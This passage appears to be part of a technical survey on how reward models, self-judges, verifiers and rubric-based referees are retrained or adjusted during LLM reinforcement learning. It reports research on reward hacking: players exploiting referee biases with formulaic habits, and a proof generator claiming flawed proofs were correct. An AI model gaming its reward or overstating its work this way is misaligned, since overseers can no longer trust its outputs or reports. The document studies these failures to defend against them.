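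The anchor is meant to prevent the reward model from separating answers that are equally good. In one example, the player had to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. Its answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" were both correct, and the reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest would have treated this small difference as a real preference. The anchor was 5.375, so SAVE counted both answers as good.

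On six reward-model benchmarks, the average score rose from 76.0 to 77.3 with Qwen3-4B as the player and to 76.7 with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest brought almost no gain, with averages of 76.1 and 76.0 respectively. Replacing the learned anchor with the actual average for each group of answers reduced the scores to about 69. A method that uses the reward model's own scores can evidently make that model much worse if it divides the answers badly.

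Wang and colleagues also froze the player and trained only the reward model. The averages were then 76.5 and 76.4, which are 0.8 and 0.3 points lower than when the player was also changing. These small differences suggest that a reward model learns slightly more when the player keeps producing new kinds of answers.

They then compared players trained with three reward models: the original, one that SAVE updated during training, and the finished SAVE model, which was kept frozen while training a fresh player. The table gives length-controlled percentage win rates against GPT-5.2's answers on AlpacaEval 2.

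| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B player | Qwen3-4B player |
|---|---|---|
| Original, frozen | 16.31 | 51.68 |
| Updated during training | 17.85 | 53.28 |
| Finished SAVE model, frozen | 20.20 | 54.24 |

For both players, the best referee was one that had learned from a changing player and was then frozen. The differences for Qwen3-4B are small and may be partly due to chance. In *EvoLM*, by contrast, joint training had a small advantage.

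The same test would help interpret J-Zero. Researchers could freeze the judge from round ten and use it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base. If the new player did as well as the original, a team could retrain a judge once and reuse it as a frozen referee. If the new player levelled off early, that would be stronger evidence that the judge has to keep changing with the player.

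## Referees retrained on checked or human-labelled answers

J-Zero and Meta-Rewarding retrain the referee on labels made inside the loop, so nothing in training shows when those labels are wrong. Other systems also retrain the referee as the player improves, but they get the new labels from people, answer keys or automatic tests.

### One model as player and referee (URPO)

A self-judge can learn from outside labels and from its own verdicts in the same training run. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, tried this with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their method, Unified Reward & Policy Optimization, uses GRPO to train one model on batches that mix three kinds of task:

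- For mathematics and coding problems, the model writes answers and a program checks them.
- For questions that come with ranked answers, the model scores the answers. Its reward is Kendall's tau, the measure that CREAM uses, between its ranking and the one in the data.
- For open instructions, the model writes eight answers and then scores all eight together. Those scores become the rewards.

The first 100 training steps leave out the open instructions, so the model practises judging before its own scores count.

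GRPO uses only differences from the group average, so the update stays the same if the model adds one point to all eight scores. This protects URPO from the simplest form of the score inflation seen in Meta-Rewarding, but not from a change in which answers the model ranks higher.

#### Comparison with a frozen referee

For the main baseline, Lu and colleagues trained a separate language model on the same ranked answers and then froze it. They call it a generative reward model because it writes out its scores, using the same format as URPO's self-judge. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores, judged by GPT-4o, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, both as percentages.

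| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, start | Frozen referee | URPO | Mathematics, start | Frozen referee | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.61 | 42.24 | 44.84 | 24.73 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after instruction tuning | 14.53 | 39.38 | 42.36 | 26.57 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.75 | 36.77 | 39.25 | 18.81 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 28.70 | 36.15 | 41.49 | 18.87 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

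URPO scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases. In mathematics, it had a clear lead only with the original Qwen2.5-7B. The score on AIME, a difficult school competition, rose from 12.08% to 16.46%. The paper emphasises this as a 36% relative improvement, which amounts to fewer than three extra problems out of 60. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B became unstable in training, so the researchers switched to a version with more training on reasoning.

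URPO differs from the baseline in more than its referee, because its player also practises judging. In a run without open instructions, the model never scored its own answers but still averaged 35.03% in mathematics, so 2.4 points of URPO's 3-point lead appeared without self-judging. Practice at ranking answers may have improved the model's reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggest, or the baseline may have lost some mathematical skill by also training on open instructions.

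Self-judging mattered much more for open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score reached 44.84% with open instructions but fell to 31.43% without them, about 10 points below the untrained model. Freezing a copy of the model after the 100-step warm-up and using it to score the rest of the run could have tested whether the referee had to keep changing.

#### Training without preference data

In their preprint, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise Meta-Rewarding for training its judge on the model's own data. They argue that a model without outside preferences may learn to exploit weaknesses in its own rewards. They call their preference data human-annotated, but also say the rankings come from human or AI preferences.

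They tested what each kind of data contributed to judging on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Qwen2.5-7B) | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and open instructions | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| Preferences only (the frozen referee) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |
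| Preferences and open instructions | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |

Without preferences, judging improved by only 5 points on average and became worse on safety. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't become a reliable referee from its own rewards alone. Yuan and colleagues' loop also did much worse without judging examples. But Lu and colleagues give no AlpacaEval score for the run without preferences, so we can't tell how much its poor referee harmed the player.

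They also conclude that practice on checkable problems makes a model a better judge, but their results are weak evidence that mathematical skill carries over to judging. Adding such problems to the preferences raised the mean from 83.55% to 85.15%. Adding open instructions instead produced most of the same gain, and accuracy on the reasoning pairs fell slightly in both cases. The improvement came mainly from hard chat, in which the worse answer is written to look attractive.

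The paper's two headline scores, 44.84% on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.15% on RewardBench, come from different models. The model that scored 85.15% on RewardBench had never trained on open instructions, so its score is not evidence that judging improves through self-play.

### A critic updated on checkable problems (Kimi K2)

URPO's preference data never changes, so the model practises judging on answers it did not write. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used the player's own latest answers to train the referee of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls this referee the critic and describes three parts of the process:

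1. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training on public and in-house preference data gives the model a basic ability to judge.
2. The player writes several answers to an open-ended prompt. The critic compares them in pairs against written criteria, and the resulting ranking determines their rewards.
3. The player also answers prompts with checkable results. These answers and their results continually update the critic.

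Kimi's announcement of the model gives mathematics and competitive programming as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as an example of one that is usually hard to check. Moonshot hopes that a critic that learns to recognise correct solutions will also get better at judging reports and stories.

The report explains the third part only in outline. The critic could plausibly be trained to prefer a correct answer over an incorrect one to the same problem, but the report does not specify the loss or the number of updates. It describes the critic as the model judging its own outputs, but does not specify whether the two roles always share the same weights.

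The player's loss is close to SPPO's. For each answer, training minimises

[ r(x,y) − r̄(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) ]²

where r̄ is the average reward for the group, π_old is the previous version of the player and β sets the size of the step. SPPO has ½ in place of the group average. As in SPPO, nothing in the loss ties the player to the original model. Moonshot adds training on hand-picked examples to prevent forgetting. It also limits the length of answers for each type of task and penalises answers that exceed the limit.

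#### What the report measures

Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tests. It scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2, while the next best model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 72.8%. In July 2025 it ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous answers, after more than 3,000 votes. These votes are particularly useful evidence because they do not depend on a model judge.

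These results describe the finished model, whose quality also depends on its pre-training, supervised data and the rest of its reinforcement learning. Moonshot does not report the critic's accuracy before and after the updates, or compare the player with one trained by a frozen critic, so the results can't show whether skill from checkable problems improved the critic's judgement of creative writing.

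There are two reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully. An answer key usually checks only the final result, so a sound derivation and an invented one can get the same reward if both end with the right answer, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking. Mathematics problems also provide no labels for qualities such as humour or tact.

#### Written criteria and confident answers

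The critic's written criteria are a separate constraint. Some set general aims, such as clarity and a natural conversational style, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. Two rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening an answer with praise for the user or the question. The other forbids explaining why the answer is good, because the player could otherwise try to persuade the critic instead of improving the answer.

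The report acknowledges that the criteria may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain, because they discourage disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. Retraining the referee on checked mathematics answers is unlikely to correct this bias in areas such as career advice, where there is no answer key to show that the player was too confident.

A more accurate referee may not solve the problem if the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained players on medical and scientific tasks with written criteria. With weak referees, the players' gains did not carry over to a stronger panel of judges from other model families. Stronger referees reduced this exploitation, but the players still became better at including required content while their factual accuracy, conciseness and overall quality declined in evaluations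 without the criteria.

### Retraining a proof verifier (DeepSeekMath-V2)

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used expert mathematicians to label proofs for its referee, because a proof has no final number to check against an answer key. The referee, called the *verifier*, reads a proof, lists any problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

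The researchers collected 17,503 problems from competitions and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs. The researchers then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

This reward covers only the score. If an expert gives a proof 0, the verifier can earn the full reward by also giving it 0, even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether each criticism is real and justifies the score. The verifier's new reward multiplies its accuracy on the score by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw can cancel the reward for a correct score.

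The average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores for the proofs were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. Expert grades on a sample of the criticisms would have been better evidence of improvement.

#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The player, which the paper calls the *generator*, writes a proof and then its own assessment of that proof. Shao and colleagues added the assessment because the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If both parts follow the required format, the reward is

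0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (grade for the assessment)

The table shows the highest reward for several combinations.

| Verifier's score | Generator's self-score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator's incentive to be honest depends on how reliably the verifier finds flaws. If the verifier finds a flaw, the generator always gets a higher reward for admitting it than for denying it. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the generator gets the full reward for claiming that the faulty proof is correct.

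#### From expert labels to automatic ones

The verifier is a refreshed referee because each iteration begins by training it. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights and trains on the verifier's scores. Before the next iteration, the researchers combine generation and verification skills in one model, which becomes the starting point for a new verifier.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and expert labelling took longer. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work. They later automated the labelling:

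1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times and accepts it by majority vote.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. The program discards any remaining proof or sends it to an expert.

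The extra computation helps because one analysis can miss a flaw that another detects. If each analysis has a 20% chance of detecting a certain flaw, sixteen independent analyses have less than a 3% chance of all missing it. But the analyses all come from the same verifier, so they may all miss a flaw that it can't detect. The proof would then get a label of 1, and the next verifier would be trained to accept that kind of mistake.

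Automatic labels completely replaced the experts' in the last two iterations. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed that these labels agreed well with the experts, but they give no figure. They also don't report the verifier's accuracy after each iteration, which would show whether the new labels kept improving it.

#### Contest results

Experts graded the finished system's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90.

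These results took a lot of computation. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then used the checks to write up to 512 improved proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed every check, while for the other problems the generator usually identified the real flaws itself. This is good evidence that the referee remained useful on difficult proofs after two iterations without new expert labels.

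The evidence from the paper's own set of 91 easier problems is weaker. DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own final verifier graded all three models, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with that kind of verifier.

Shao and colleagues did not train a generator against the first verifier throughout, so they can't say how much retraining the verifier contributed. They also did not test whether learning to check proofs made the model a better judge of ordinary writing.

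### How well outside labels limit drift

The systems differ most in which answers get outside labels:

| | URPO | Kimi K2 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels for the referee | Existing preference rankings | Preference data, then results on checkable prompts | Experts, then automatic labelling |
| Answers with new labels | None, since the collection is fixed | The player's latest answers to checkable prompts | The player's latest proofs |
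| Timing | In every mixed batch | Throughout reinforcement learning | In each iteration, with no new expert labels in the last two |
| Evidence that skill on checkable tasks improves open-ended judging | Weak | No separate test | No test |

Training on outside labels can limit a self-judge's drift without removing it, and frequent labels limit it more. Suppose the judge's bias grows by one point each round, and training on outside labels then halves the accumulated bias. With labels every round, the bias settles between one and two points. With labels every fifth round, it swings between five and ten. If the labels stop, it grows by another point each round.

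This calculation assumes that the labels reveal the bias. URPO's fixed rankings can stop the model from forgetting how to judge the answers in them, but they may not expose a new trick that appears only in the player's later answers. Kimi K2's checks can expose such a trick if it also appears in mathematics or code. In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts labelled the same kind of work the player was learning to produce. Such labels match the task most closely, but they are also the most expensive.

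Even a small error rate can make a referee useless, whether or not its weights change. *RLVP* (2026) compared a critic that shared the player's weights with a fixed rule for detecting unwanted actions by software agents. In one test, every attempt at the main task failed, so the player could learn only from the penalties for unwanted actions. The rule worked with every random seed. The critic caught every violation that the rule caught, but the player learned nothing useful from it. A frozen critic failed in the same way. The paper attributes both failures to false alarms, which occurred about 6% of the time. If one action in twenty breaks a rule, a critic with that false-alarm rate will penalise slightly more permitted actions than violations.

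## A frozen scorer with criteria that change

Another design freezes the scoring model and changes only its *rubric*, the list of written criteria, usually weighted, that it applies. A new rubric changes how the model grades, so the standard can change along with the player without retraining. People can also read the rubric to see what changed, which they can't do with the billions of parameters that retraining alters.

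### Criteria that separate new answers from old

*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, describes a version of this design that needs no human labels. *EvoLM* is the full paper. In its main experiment, Qwen3-8B is both the player and the criteria-writer, with a different prompt for each role, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B is the judge. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps:

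1. The model writes a rubric for each question and eight answers. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric, and the player learns from the scores by reinforcement learning.
2. The training program pairs a current answer with one that the player wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, taken from a replay buffer. The model writes several rubrics for the question, and the judge scores both answers under each. A rubric earns more if it favours the newer answer.

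In the workshop version, the reward for a rubric is 1 if the judge ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The full paper uses

reward = 0.7 × (newer answer's score − older answer's score) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric's format is valid, otherwise 0)

If the judge uses a valid rubric and scores the newer answer 0.8 and the older one 0.5, the reward is 0.51. If the scores are reversed, the reward is 0.09. The criteria-writer is given only the question, so it can't write a rubric that simply describes the newer answer.

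#### Results on twelve benchmarks

The workshop abstract reports an average of 69.5% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a player trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 68.4% to 68.7% when the criteria-writer finished training before the player started. The table shows the full paper's results in per cent, with the average recalculated to exclude the coding test HumanEval+.

| Referee | All twelve | HumanEval+ | Other eleven | AlpacaEval |
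|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 73.7 | 67.0 | 45.9 |
| Criteria-writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| Criteria-writer trained with the player | 69.3 | 86.2 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| Frozen Skywork reward model, no rubric | 59.7 | 47.9 | 60.7 | 28.3 |

HumanEval+ accounts for about 90% of the lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics. On the other eleven tests, the lead is 0.3 points. Players trained with rubrics from the two untrained writers did better on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the twelve. The evidence is therefore weakest for tasks that most need written criteria. The paper also gives no score for Qwen3-8B before training, so we can't tell how much any of these referees improved it.

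Skywork produced the worst player of any referee, although Skywork itself scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of referees, and the co-trained rubrics with their small judge scored only 46.0%. The researchers attribute this to overoptimisation. That is plausible, but a final score can't show whether the player first improved and then declined.

#### Does the judge's size matter?

The researchers repeated the training with frozen judges of six sizes:

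| Judge | RewardBench 2 (%) | Player's average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 67.7 |

They conclude that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. However, the smallest judge's player outscored the one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics, even though that judge did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2 (about 25%, since most questions ask for the best of four answers). In the workshop version, the smallest judge's player reached 70.0%, higher than the main result.

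A simpler explanation is that scores on these benchmarks depend little on the referee's accuracy. Another run supports this. With the 0-or-1 reward and no reward for valid format, only 23% of the rubrics were valid by the end of training, but the player still averaged 69.5%.

Other settings made similarly small differences. Alternating every 2 steps gave 67.9%, every 50 steps 69.3% and every 100 steps 68.7%. This is one of the few comparisons of refresh intervals, but the paper gives no error bars, so the differences may be noise. On OLMo-3-7B, co-training beat rubrics from the untrained model by only 0.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.8% when it trained its own criteria-writer and 46.9% when it used a frozen copy of the trained Qwen writer.

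#### When newer answers are not better

*EvoLM*'s case for self-improvement assumes that newer answers are better. As in J-Zero, labels based on an assumed order can reinforce a habit that raises the player's score without improving its answers. In *EvoLM*, a criterion that gives credit for such a habit will separate new answers from old and receive a high reward, so the player will learn the habit faster.

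Mutual-Taught also assumes that newer answers are better, but it stops if its reward model no longer scores them clearly higher than the older ones. *EvoLM* has no such rule and reports no outside check on how often the newer answer is better.

It does compare the finished rubrics with ones written by experts. On health questions, rankings from the trained model's rubrics matched those from the experts' rubrics for 58.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model's. On research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 57.2%. Training seems to have moved the criteria slightly towards expert opinion, though agreement was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

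### Penalties added during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a frozen reward model as the main referee and add written penalties for habits that it overrates. Their method, Dynalize, has these steps:

1. Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the player's recent answers. It also sees their reward scores and whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt.
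2. It looks for bad habits in the higher-scoring answers and can add one penalty to the list, provided that the habit appears in answers to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the whole list.
4. The training program drops a penalty once the player's answers no longer trigger it.

The player's reward is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

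For example, an answer that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties receives 0.4, so it loses to a plainer answer that scores 0.9 and triggers none.

#### How long training stayed useful

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the outside test was MindEval, in which a judge rates conversations with a simulated patient on a scale of 1 to 6. The creative writing reward model was trained on human preferences between stories, and the outside test was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored out of 100.

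| Task | Referee | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality on the outside test fell. In Baldo and colleagues' figures, Dynalize slows this decline but does not stop it, although they say it does. With Dynalize, the fall from the best checkpoint to step 200 was a little under 40% as large as in the ordinary run. Both Dynalize players still finished above the ordinary run's best checkpoint, so stopping that run early would not have matched them.

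Without penalties, the habits became extreme. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the player's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

About half of Dynalize's final lead in counselling comes from the part of MindEval that rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The prompt for GLM 5.2 gives formulaic openings and templated structure as examples of what to look for, so the penalties and the test partly target the same faults. The other half comes from the Dynalize player's higher scores on four clinical measures.

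GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged both tests. Two other judges confirmed the counselling result, with final leads of 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with GLM's 0.45. The paper reports no human ratings of the players' answers.

#### Retraining the reward model instead

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the discovered habits could be used to repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 preference pairs from the player's counselling replies during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added the pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model and used it to train a new player.

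The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The player still exploited it. As before, the player's MindEval score rose and then fell, while the score the reward model gave it kept rising.

When the researchers ran Dynalize with the retrained model, most of the penalties it found were new. One was for abrupt replies such as "Night.", whereas many of the original penalties were for padding, so the retraining may have replaced one bias with its opposite. The penalty for "stacked multi-part questions" appeared both before and after retraining.

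This experiment shows that correcting known faults once is not enough, and that test accuracy does little to predict what a player will exploit. It doesn't show that retraining always fails, because the researchers retrained the reward model only once and then froze it for the whole run, whereas J-Zero retrains its judge every round. A reply also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model to count as preferred, so the new pairs probably passed on any of that model's biases that the penalties didn't target.

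### Training the judge as well

Rubric-ARM trains the judge along with the criteria-writer, so the scorer is no longer frozen while the criteria change. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of Qwen3-8B and a collection of answer pairs with preference labels. They first fine-tune both copies on examples of rubrics and judgements. They then use reinforcement learning, alternating between training the judge with the criteria-writer fixed and training the criteria-writer with the judge fixed, starting with the judge. In both phases, the main reward is 1 if the judge picks the answer labelled as preferred and 0 otherwise.

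The average score on ten measures of judging was 58.9% for the untrained model, 70.1% for an earlier system trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and 74.8% for Rubric-ARM. Training the criteria-writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's score to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained judge gives the criteria-writer noisy rewards. But about 70% of the drop came from one measure, and most of that disappeared when a vote over five judgements decided each pair.

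The labels come from outside the loop, so unlike *EvoLM*, Rubric-ARM does not depend on newer answers being better. But it never adapts to the player, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because Xu and colleagues freeze both the criteria-writer and the judge before training the player. The player's average score on three benchmarks rose in each of three rounds of DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% before training to 42.5% with one round of DPO and 44.0% with the iterative version.

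*EvoLM* used the finished Rubric-ARM models as a frozen referee for its own player. The player averaged 67.5% with this referee and 69.3% with *EvoLM*'s co-trained rubrics. More than a third of that gap again comes from HumanEval+.

Changing the judge also makes the criteria less informative to a person reading them. If the same answer gets a different score under the same rubric a month later, the judge must have changed how it applies the rubric, and the rubric's text won't show how. With a frozen judge, the score should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the judge's output.

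### What people can see in the criteria

Readable criteria let people see how a standard is changing before the player has fully learned it. *EvoLM* shows rubrics from different stages of training for a user who asks for help with a constant sense of dread. At step 100, clear and empathetic language had a weight of 0.30. By step 1,000, an empathetic and supportive tone had a weight of 0.10, while practical coping strategies had 0.60. A counsellor could read these rubrics and object to the change, which would be much harder to find inside a reward model.

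Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% with the untrained model to 0.3% after training. The share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the final rubric put 80% of the weight on the answer being 144. The researchers say that the criteria-writer discovers this strategy, but its prompt already includes an instruction to state the expected answer to such questions and a suggested weight of 0.8.

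Putting the answer in the rubric makes the judge's task easier, but it also makes the score depend on the criteria-writer's solution. The criteria-writer shares its weights with the player, so both may make the same mistake. If they do, the judge will reward the wrong answer. Judges that solve a problem before scoring it can similarly carry their own errors into the score. A reader can catch the mistake only by solving the problem too.

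People can also inspect only the criteria that have been written. Dynalize finds a habit only after it has appeared in the player's answers, and only if GLM 5.2 identifies it as a fault. If GLM 5.2 judged an invented clinical fact to be correct, the invention would not lead to a penalty.

Some penalties also come too late, because a penalty can reduce a habit only while the player still writes some answers that don't show it. As in GRPO, only differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt count, and here each group has 16 answers. If all 16 begin with "Okay", each loses half a point and the penalty has no effect.

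Penalties can also be too broad. One discourages reassuring a patient that an exercise won't be a burden, though a patient may sometimes need that reassurance. No human approved the penalties before they took effect. The counselling run added only 20 in 200 steps, so a clinician could have reviewed them all in a few minutes.
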